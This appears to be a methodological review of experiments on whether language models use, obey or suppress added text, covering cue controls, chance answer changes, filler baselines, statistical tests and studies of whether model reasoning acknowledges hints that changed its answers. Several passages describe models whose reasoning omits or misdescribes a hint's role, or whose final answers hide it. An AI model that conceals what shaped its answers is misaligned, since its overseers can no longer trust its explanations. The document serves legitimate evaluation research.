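Webson and colleagues gave each participant four control items after the test item to check that people could do both tasks. Two items used an odd task, such as counting similar words, and in the other two participants were asked directly whether the statement followed. Of the 504 participants who hadn't rushed, 384 got both direct items right, and their results on the test item were much like everyone else's. So being bad at the more natural task isn't enough to explain why people followed the odd instructions.

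Only 238 of the 504 participants got both odd-task items right, compared with about 126 expected from random guessing. This is weaker evidence of competence than Webson and colleagues suggest, unless some of the others again answered a different question from the one on the screen. Only the human participants received control items, so a model's wrong answer could mean either that it ignored the odd instruction or that it followed it but did the task incorrectly.

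A small pilot shows how the reinterpretation happens. Participants had to judge whether sentences were grammatical, though all of them were. One participant, who received no feedback, wrote that perhaps grammar also covered whether the statement was valid given the text. This person disobeyed the literal instruction by looking for a sensible purpose behind it, much as Hermes did with the French translations.

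An order to give a wrong answer to a science question is just as odd. A model that answers correctly may have treated the order as a mistake, so its answer is weak evidence about whether it can use added text. The experimenter can reduce this risk by giving a reason for the order. *FutureBench* (2026) includes a prompt that warns the model that the context may be deliberately misleading and tells it to give precedence to its own knowledge. The prompt still allows for cautious use of the context, which the model should rely on if it has no knowledge of the topic. This exception is useful as a positive control, because a model that obeys the whole instruction must take answers from the context when it doesn't know them.

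### Not reading, not obeying and not suppressing

A model that does badly in a paired test may not have read the added text, may not have obeyed the instruction, or may have been unable to suppress what it read. Suppose a cue names option A, and three invented models choose A at these rates:

| | Doesn't read the cue | Doesn't obey | Can't fully suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 10% | 10% | 10% |
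| Cue, no instruction | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Cue, instruction to use it | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Cue, instruction to disregard it | 10% | 60% | 25% |

The model that doesn't read the cue looks perfect in the last row, and only the "use" condition reveals this failure. In the middle column, the instruction to disregard the cue has no effect. In the right-hand column, it has a large effect, but the model still chooses A more often than it would without the cue. Detecting this remaining influence requires the no-cue baseline.

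The 25% could also come from a model that followed the instruction perfectly on 70% of the questions and not at all on the others. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to look at the probabilities on individual questions.

Probabilities can also show that an instruction had an effect even though a stronger influence outweighed it. In *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) asked the very old model GPT-2 to continue "The alphabet except H: A-B-C-D-E-F-G-". The raw score of "H" was 3.0 higher than that of "I", compared with 5.7 higher without the words "The alphabet except H:". The instruction cut the lead by 2.7, but the forbidden letter still scored higher. The model used the instruction without following it, just as a hint can weaken an answer without changing it.

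Douglas and colleagues call the familiar pattern a strong prior if the next-token probabilities are almost the same with and without the instruction. In the GPT-2 example, they could get the right letter by multiplying the change that the instruction caused in each raw score by four and adding the result to the scores. In tests with multipliers of one and two, the method improved accuracy in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. The models had evidently picked up some information from the instruction even when it didn't determine the answer.

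### Known outcomes and secret words

Forecasting is a demanding test of suppression because the model has to disregard facts from its training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 470 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. About 200 of the questions were decided before any model's training data ended, and the rest were decided after all the models' training data ended. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 2023.

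The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), known as the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about the same on both sets, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The later questions came with the same instruction, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the remaining gap. The later questions also weren't much harder, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one.

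A comparison of two models on the same questions supports this. For events in late 2024, DeepSeek V3.2, whose training data extended past them, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 versus 0.21).

The models appeared to obey, as over 98% of their written reasoning contained no explicit reference to later events. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitical ones, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to heavier news coverage of events such as elections. These results fit incomplete suppression better than a refusal to comply, although the average scores can't rule out that the models obeyed on some questions and not others.

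*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) is closer to the Paris test. Each of its 689 questions has one answer for a model that knows of later events and a different, plausible answer for one that has forgotten them. A single response therefore shows which knowledge the model used, without the need to compare two sets of questions.

Information in the prompt can be hard to suppress. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in any story, but the topics, images and settings could still reveal it. A second model, given two candidate words, picked the secret one up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

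When told more strongly to hide the word, the writers steered so far from it that the guesser did worse than chance. The secret still affected the stories, but in the opposite direction, as six peers' correct answers had affected Llama 3.1 70B. Short jokes showed no leakage because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A test whose output has little room to vary can therefore miss an influence that a longer text would reveal.

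An instruction to disregard something can change the behaviour that the experimenter wanted to measure. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated how aversive a task was and could use a tool whose description mentioned strain. Their ratings fell after they used it. When instructed to treat the description's wording as cosmetic, Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after using the tool. Claude Opus 4.5, which had used the tool 32 times without this instruction, never used it with the instruction. The instruction clearly affected Opus, but because Opus never used the tool, the experiment could not show whether the wording would still have influenced its ratings.

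Irrelevant numbers, known as anchors, would also suit a paired test. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how far anchors shifted the answer probabilities of six open models and included a positive control. An experimenter could repeat such measurements with an instruction to disregard the number. The experimenter would also need to check each model's confidence, because a confident model might seem to follow an instruction that had no effect on it. According to a summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

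### Avoiding the option that the cue names

A model needs to know the right answer to follow the 2024 instruction to answer wrongly, but it doesn't need to read any hint. If it is instead told to avoid whichever option the hint names, it has to read the hint to find out which letter to avoid, but it doesn't need to know anything about magnets.

The experimenter should combine this instruction with both true and false hints. Llama 3.1 70B, which gets 82% of MMLU right unaided, would then have roughly the following accuracy, depending on what it does:

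| | Ignores the hint and the instruction | Avoids the named option | Tries to answer wrongly, whatever the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 82% | 0% | 6% |
| False hint | 82% | 82% or slightly more | 6% |

False hints alone would be nearly useless for detecting whether a model has read the hint, because it rarely chooses the named wrong option anyway. With a true hint, a model that obeys the instruction to avoid the hinted answer must give up an answer it would otherwise have chosen. This makes true hints informative even on questions the model already gets right, where an ordinary true hint could not raise accuracy. False hints are still needed to identify a model that has taken the instruction as a general order to be wrong.

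When the instruction is to avoid the letter named in the hint, mechanical copying can't be mistaken for obedience, because copying pushes the model towards that letter. A model that reliably avoids the letter, whether the hint is true or false, must have read the hint and combined it with the instruction. If it does so even on questions where it strongly favours the right answer, it can read hints on the same questions where a false hint fails to change its answer.

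The model might still not use the same hint when nothing in the prompt draws attention to it. Placing the instruction after the hint reduces this uncertainty, because the internal state at the hint's tokens is then the same with and without the instruction. Any information about the named letter that the model retrieves from those tokens was therefore already there in the ordinary hint experiment. This design still doesn't show whether the model retrieves that information without being told to.

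## How often answers change anyway

Suppose a model switches to the cued option on 6% of questions after an experimenter adds a cue. This is evidence that the model used the cue only if it switches to that option less often without the cue. Experimenters can check this by measuring the chance-change rate, which is how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) estimated how often answers change for reasons other than the cue added to the prompt, using models that are now out of date. Randomness and sensitivity to the prompt changed about 1% to 5% of answers. With cues, the reasoning models switched answers on about 10% to 30% of questions. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of a strong cue's effect, but up to half of a weak one's if all the chance changes went to the cued option.

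A model's answers can change even when nothing relevant has been added to the prompt, for three reasons. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, added text makes the prompt longer and can move the question, and the content of irrelevant text can affect the answer. Running the unchanged prompt a second time measures only the variation between runs. Adding meaningless text of the same length as the cue also measures the effect of length and position, and adding ordinary but irrelevant text measures the effect of content as well.

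### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability. The invented model answers B in 80% of runs, A in 10%, and C and D in 5% each, so two runs of the same prompt give different answers 34.5% of the time. An experimenter who compares one baseline run with one hinted run would record a switch to A on 9% of such questions even if the hint did nothing, because that is how often the first run gives another answer and the second gives A. *Lie to Me* compares single runs in this way, so some of its switches may be due to chance.

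Keeping only the questions that the model got right at baseline doesn't rule out chance changes, because the model may have been lucky on that one run. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will usually pass the baseline check, but it still has a 20% chance of getting the question wrong on the next run with the same prompt.

Repeated runs of the same prompt on a hosted model often differ even at temperature 0, the setting that makes the model always choose its most probable token. This happens because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken*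 (2026) explains that the same prompt can get slightly different scores in different batches, even when the calculation is fully deterministic for a given batch. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), names varying server load as the main cause. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns its users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these tiny differences matter when the two leading tokens have almost the same score. Chance changes at temperature 0 should therefore be most common on questions where the model scores two answers almost equally, and a weak cue also has the most effect on those questions. In a written answer, one different token near the start can also change the rest of the reasoning.

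A filler control is needed even if answers are perfectly repeatable. At temperature 0, a model that assigns B a probability of 51% and the alternative 49% gives B every time, as does a model that assigns them 99% and 1%. Repeated runs of the same prompt would show no changes for either model, but almost any added sentence could change the first model's answer.

Guo and colleagues sampled each question hundreds of times and estimated the log-odds of an option as log((*k* + ½)/(*n* − *k* + ½)), where *k* is the number of times the model chose that option in *n* valid runs. The added halves keep the estimate finite when *k* is 0 or *n*. With 500 runs, the estimate can't exceed 6.9, so a hint can't raise it for an option that the model already chooses every time.

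### Pseudo-words before a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how irrelevant text affects the eight models in the table below. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA. They turned reasoning off or, if a model didn't allow that, set it to the lowest level.

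The researchers made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters, and placed them before the questions. They ran each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each text, all at temperature 1.

For each question, they subtracted the accuracy without the text from the accuracy with it. The average of these differences is the change in total accuracy. They call the average of the absolute differences instability. If the text lowers accuracy on one question from 90% to 40% and raises it on another from 40% to 90%, total accuracy stays the same but instability is 50 points.

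Sampling noise alone produces some instability, since two sets of 20 runs rarely give exactly the same accuracy. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers drew both sides of the comparison from the runs without added text, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results. The table below gives the figures for MMLU-Pro in percentage points. The last column is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, minus the noise floor for that measure.

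| | Accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Noise floor | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 47.3 |
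| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved by 6.5 points on average. Noise explains about 2.2 of those points, and the other 4.3 must come from gains and losses of about equal size.

Across all four question sets, total accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points in 27 of the 32 combinations. The largest changes were a gain of 8.5 points for Gemini on GPQA and a loss of 5.9 points for DeepSeek on SimpleQA. Instability after correction reached 13.6 points, and the loss on the worst tenth of questions reached 53.2 points. The tenth of questions with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses together account for 88.3% of the total change, so accuracy on most questions hardly changed.

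Picking the worst tenth of questions from noisy results exaggerates the damage, because some questions land there by chance. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues chose the questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on the other half. This loss was larger than the figure corrected for the noise floor in 31 of the 32 combinations (for example, 29.0 instead of 26.2 for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro), so subtracting the noise floor, if anything, removes too much.

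These figures measure changes in accuracy, so they may understate how many answers changed. Accuracy stays the same when a model switches from one wrong option to another. Averaging over ten texts also hides cases where one text helps on a question and another hurts.

### Choosing the filler

The length of the added text affected which answers changed. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause some instability. With GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A one-line hint needs a one-line filler as its control, because a long filler would change the answers to different questions.

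The type of text mattered too. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 unrelated questions. The conversation caused the most instability, perhaps because it looked most like the task. The changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.37 between types of text, so length and position are unlikely to explain all of them.

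Researchers also cannot use another model's chance-change rate. The same model's changes were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the runs for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, but the correlation between models averaged 0.00. Further training raised the instability of Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU from 3.7 points in the base version to 6.3. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 points to 1.3, so a filler condition should use the same reasoning settings as the hint condition.

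Even text that contains no information can change many of a model's answers while leaving the number of correct ones almost the same. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model ignored added text.

### Random documents and misleading ones

Total accuracy does fall in some tests with irrelevant text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (*Lost in the Noise*, 2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven sets of tasks: questions about retrieved documents, reasoning problems, questions about a model's values and biases, and customer-service tasks that require tools. They presented each of the 2,766 examples alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for that task.

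The table shows ordinary averages of the eleven published scores for four of the models.

| | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Lee and colleagues report larger drops, including one of 80.6% for the small DeepSeek model with hard negatives. They average scores using the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The drop is 45% with an ordinary average.

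A hard negative is unsuitable as a negative control because its content is related to the question. On one set of questions about retrieved documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 without a distractor, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a hard negative. An experimenter who used hard negatives as filler would measure a very high rate of answers changing by chance and could miss a real effect of the cue.

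The paper also claims that random distractors alone can break a model's alignment. It cites a social bias test on which Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek R1's fell from 93.0 to 33.7. But its table lists both low scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, which supports the claim much less strongly.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results. On GPQA, a random document lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b by 2.9 points, close to the 2.1 points it lost with pseudo-words. The model lost more on other tasks, such as questions about survival instinct, where its score fell from 84.7 to 49.5. Some of the smaller differences could also be chance. The mathematics contest in the set has only 30 problems, so this model's drop from 93.0 to 86.7 is about two problems. The researchers also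 removed distractors that might help, which biases the results towards losses, but they removed only 2.7% of the data.

### Removing the information that should decide the answer

A model can also give the right answer without using the information that is supposed to determine it. In a removal control, researchers delete that information and check whether the model still does better than chance.

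Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used such a control in a study of sentence stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The study tested whether 17 models preferred the better sentence in 282 such pairs. In most pairs, a background sentence determined which sentence was better. In the rest, the beginning of the sentence did.

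But a model could do well without reading the background by always preferring a stressed noun, because people stress nouns more often than words like "the". Pasternak therefore ran every item again with the background or beginning removed. The larger models still scored slightly but significantly above chance, so the items were somewhat biased. Scores were much higher with the full text, up to 95.3% for Gemma 4 31B, which a preference for certain words can't explain.

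He also controlled for position. When a model had to choose between sentences A and B, he presented each pair in both orders. He then added up the log-probabilities of the right letters and of the wrong letters separately over the two prompts, so that a constant preference for the letter A would cancel out.

Pasternak compares the risk of bias to an observation by Gururangan and colleagues (2018) about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. A partial-input baseline for this task shows a model only the statement. If the model scores above chance, the wording of the statements reveals some of the answers, as the answer options did when Samsami and colleagues deleted the question.

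The result is weaker evidence of what the model does with the full input. A model might guess from the wording without the passage but rely on the passage when it is available. A score at chance without the passage doesn't rule out shortcuts either. If every true statement repeated a rare word from its passage, a model could get all the answers by matching words, and this rule would fail completely once the passage was removed. A stronger design would present the same two sentences with two different backgrounds, with a different sentence being the better one in each. Any rule that uses only the sentences would then be right exactly half the time.

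### Correcting for chance switches

Chance switches also distort studies of whether models mention a hint in their reasoning. If an answer changed by chance, the hint wasn't the cause, and the model can't be blamed for leaving it out. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the score that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, with a correction for this:

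Verb = min{ (1/α) × (1/|F|) × Σ 1[E verbalizes h], 1 }

Here *h* is the option that the hint names, *F* is the set of questions whose answer changed to *h* when the hint was added, and |F| is the number of those questions. *E* is the model's explanation, and 1[E verbalizes h] is 1 if the explanation names the hint as a reason and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the questions in *F*. The factor α, between 0 and 1, adjusts for answers that changed by chance, and the minimum keeps the score from exceeding 1.

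One way to estimate α is to run a filler condition and calculate the share of switches beyond those expected by chance. If 60 answers switch to the hinted option with the hint and 25 do with filler, α is (60 − 25)/60, or 0.58. If 21 of the 60 explanations mention the hint, the raw score is 21/60, or 35%, and the corrected score is 21/35, or 60%. This assumes that explanations of chance switches never mention the hint. If some do, the corrected score is too high.

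Without filler, an experimenter could use changes to the other options to estimate how many answers switch to the hinted option by chance. On a four-option question where the baseline answer wasn't the hinted option, a random change can end on the hinted option or on either of two others. If all three are equally likely, the number of chance switches to the hinted option should be about half the total number of changes to the other two. Filler avoids two problems with this estimate. Chance changes tend to go to the model's second choice, which differs from question to question, and the hint draws answers away from the other options.

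The correction matters most when switches are rare. Luo and colleagues had 86 switched answers from Gemma 4 12B out of 2,000 questions (4.3%), which is within the range that Chua and Evans gave for changes without a cue. *CRoS* (2026) instead makes chance switches less likely by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and, relative to the same baseline answers, switches to the cued option on 60 of them with the cue and 25 with filler. The difference is 35 questions, or 3.5 percentage points. About 42% of the switches with the cue (25 of the 60) would have been expected anyway.

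Whether chance could produce this difference depends on how many questions switched in both conditions. Suppose there were ten.

| | Switched with filler | Did not switch with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Switched with the cue | 10 | 50 |
| Did not switch with the cue | 15 | 925 |

McNemar's paired test uses only the 65 discordant questions, where the two conditions gave different results. If the cue had no more effect than the filler, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 15 would be about 0.00002. If no question had switched in both conditions, the split would be 60 to 25 and the probability about 0.0002, so chance is a very poor explanation in either case.

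The size of the effect is less certain. With ten questions in common, the 95% interval for the difference is 1.9 to 5.1 points. The test also doesn't show which 35 switches the cue caused, or whether they happened because of the cue's claim or only because it named a letter.

Varying the source's stated reliability helps with that last problem, but even a source described as worthless can change answers. Guo and colleagues found that two models became more likely to choose an option when a predictor recommended it, even when the prompt said the predictor had zero accuracy.

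### When "no effect" is justified

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If a cue produces no switches in 100 questions, its true switching rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after zero events in *n* trials is about 3/*n*.

To claim that a cue has no effect, an experimenter must first decide how large a difference would be negligible, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie inside the chosen margin. The number of questions needed is roughly:

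n = 8.56 × d / m²

*d* is the share of discordant questions and *m* is the margin. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero. If the cue and the filler each cause switches on 2.5% of questions, and never on the same ones, *d* is 0.05.

| Largest difference treated as negligible | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | about 1,100 |
| 1 percentage point | about 4,300 |
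| 0.5 percentage points | about 17,000 |

Even if 25 answers switched in each condition of the 1,000-question experiment, the true difference between conditions could still be as large as about 1.2 percentage points in either direction, nearly half the rate at which answers change by chance.

Running each question more often reduces the noise in its result but doesn't replace a larger set of questions, because repeated runs of one question provide little information about others. Repeated runs are still necessary because a cue can move a model's answers toward the cued option on some questions and away from it on others. The average effect of such a cue can be zero, as it nearly was for right answers from peers with Llama 3.1 405B. The experimenter therefore also has to count switches away from the cued option and compare the changes on each question with their noise floor.

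## Evidence from reasoning text and internal activity

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes discuss the added information there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) prints Gemini 3 Flash's response to a question about the chemical symbol for gold. The prompt included a claim that the textbook gave the answer as option C, "Gd". The model remarked on this claim, checked all four options and answered "Au".

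The model described the textbook claim, so it must have encoded it. But the claim may not have affected its choice, since the model might have checked the same four options anyway. And if the reasoning had never mentioned the textbook, the model could still have used the claim. To judge how reliable reasoning text is as evidence, researchers need to know how often models fail to mention hints that changed their answers, and how often they report hints that had no effect or weren't in the prompt.

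### The standard rule and what it leaves out

Most studies of reasoning text examine only cases where the model switches from its baseline answer to the option named by an added hint. They count the hint as influential in these cases. The mention rate is the share of influential hints that the reasoning acknowledges, before any correction for chance switches.

This rule leaves out hints that the model considered but rejected, because they didn't change its answer. It also leaves out hints that name the baseline answer, even if they increased the model's confidence in that answer.

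In *Lie to Me*, 12 models answered 498 questions with each of five written false hints, for a total of 29,880 runs. Only 10,276 (34%) met the rule, so the mention rates don't cover the reasoning in the other 66%. Some of the excluded hints named a wrong answer that the model had already given at baseline. OLMo-3-7B got about 32% of the questions wrong at baseline. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the hint would have matched its baseline answer on roughly 11% of the questions.

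The rule fits true hints even less well, because they often name the baseline answer. Models may also rarely mention true hints. According to *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Mention rates depend on the classifier

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to two reasoning models from early 2025. *Lie to Me* reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open-weight models, whose acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. *Lie to Me* used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for an acknowledgement than Chen's study did, and the hosted model may have changed.

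The criterion alone can make a large difference. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion to his *Lie to Me*, compared three classifiers on the same 10,276 responses. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second passed any response without such a phrase to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 alone to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

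| Source of the hint | Influential hints | Phrases plus three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
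| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Young gives an overall rate of 74.4% for the phrase search alone. His rates for each model are consistent with that figure, but his rates for each type of hint average 81.9%, and he doesn't explain the difference.

For the professor hint, the second and third classifiers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the phrases and three judges, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

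The phrase search and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree mostly about responses that mention the professor's choice of B, then analyse the chemistry and report reaching B as well. The phrase search counts these responses as acknowledging the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because they present the analysis as independent of the professor. Young considers both readings defensible. In every case, though, the model gave a different answer without the hint. Unless the answer changed by chance, the response mentions the hint but misdescribes its role, which a yes-or-no classifier can't record.

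The three judges also saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, or roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B's median reasoning length was 3,818 tokens, so the judges may have missed acknowledgements that came later.

The result also depends on which part of the output the researcher reads. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search and found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. The paper interprets the gap as suppression, but a final answer may be too short to recount what led to it.

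### Reports of hints that are not there

Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025 with hints that all named wrong options. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Most of Young's rates are far higher, but they use a different denominator. Mehta's includes every trial with a hint, even those in which the model kept the right answer and may have had no influence to report.

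Across the main experiment, the models chose the hinted option in 1,281 trials and mentioned the hint in 899 of them, or 70%. This rate overstates how often models would ordinarily mention a hint, because about a third of the trials told them to look for hints. Still, the difference between 70% and 20.7% shows why it is important to check what each mention rate is a percentage of before comparing them.

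Mehta instructed the models to check the question for hints, such as suggested answers or metadata tags, and to state what they noticed. With a hint present, all 1,969 responses in the main experiment counted as mentioning it. Mehta then gave the same instruction with 220 questions that contained no hint, and 150 responses (68.2%) still counted as reporting one. In one of these trials, Claude Opus 4 had to name the largest mammal. It listed the phrase "largest mammal" and the fact that the blue whale is a well-known answer as potential hints.

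The 68.2% applies only to questions without hints, when the model was told to look for them, and is not the share of all reported hints that were false. Mehta has no such control for the ordinary instruction, so the number of false reports among the 20.7% is unknown.

The figure may also include truthful responses. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", without checking the results by hand, so a response such as "I found no hints" would have counted as reporting one. Whether the mistakes come from the models or from the keyword search, the count of mentions can be high even when the prompt contains no hint, so a mention does not prove use. A study of reasoning text needs its own negative control, with the same instruction and classifier but no hint.

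Mehta also asked the models, after they had answered, whether they had noticed any hints. Under the ordinary instruction they said yes in 99.4% of trials, and he concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the original question and its hint were still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint by reading the prompt again, which makes its reply weak evidence about what happened while it was working out its first answer. Mehta notes that the follow-up question may also have encouraged models to say yes.

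The instruction to look for hints also seems to have changed the answers. In another experiment, accuracy was 27.7% with this instruction and 43.6% without it, while the share of hinted answers was 53.2% with it and 29.5% without it. The two conditions did not use matched questions, so some of the difference may come from question difficulty. But if the effect is real, asking a model to report its use of a hint makes it use the hint more.

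### Hints that act without a mention

If a hint changes a model's answer but the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, many researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over a whole network, and an unmentioned hint may still have shaped the steps the model wrote down.

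The experiments used three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B), and some were repeated with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The three hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer given in metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option, which had marked the correct option in earlier worked examples. When the small models switched to the hinted option, they didn't mention the hint in about 80% or more of cases.

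Their first test was repeated sampling. They ran each question 128 times with the hint and kept the runs that gave the hinted answer. If *n* runs qualify and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one mention is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, the small models' curves hardly rose.

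The chance of at least one mention in *k* runs can only grow with *k*, though Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its runs has a 0.89 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 runs, even though 87% of its reasoning texts omit it. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that random mentions would have produced similar growth for all three hints, but growth would differ if the rates per run differed. A model that mentions a hint in 0.1% of runs has only a 0.02 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16.

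The classifier's mistakes also accumulate with repeated sampling. On 100 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, their judge model had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These rates are consistent with 14 flagged responses, 5 of them correct, and 11 missed mentions, which would mean the judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the responses that had no mention. If these false alarms were independent from run to run, they alone would raise the score to about 0.85 after 16 runs. The flat curves for the other hints suggest that false alarms were much rarer for those hints, but Gemma's score of 0.9 with the professor hint is hard to trust.

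### Direct and indirect effects

The second test was causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. The intermediate step here is the written reasoning. To find the hint's direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote without it. To find the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the hint out of the prompt but inserts the reasoning that the model wrote with it. Both effects are changes in the probability of the hinted option, as in this invented example:

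| Prompt | Inserted reasoning | Probability of the hinted option |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.40 |

The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30. They don't have to add up to the hint's total effect, because the hint and the reasoning can strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

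Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. In Qwen3 32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning written under that hint made the model less likely to choose the hinted option.

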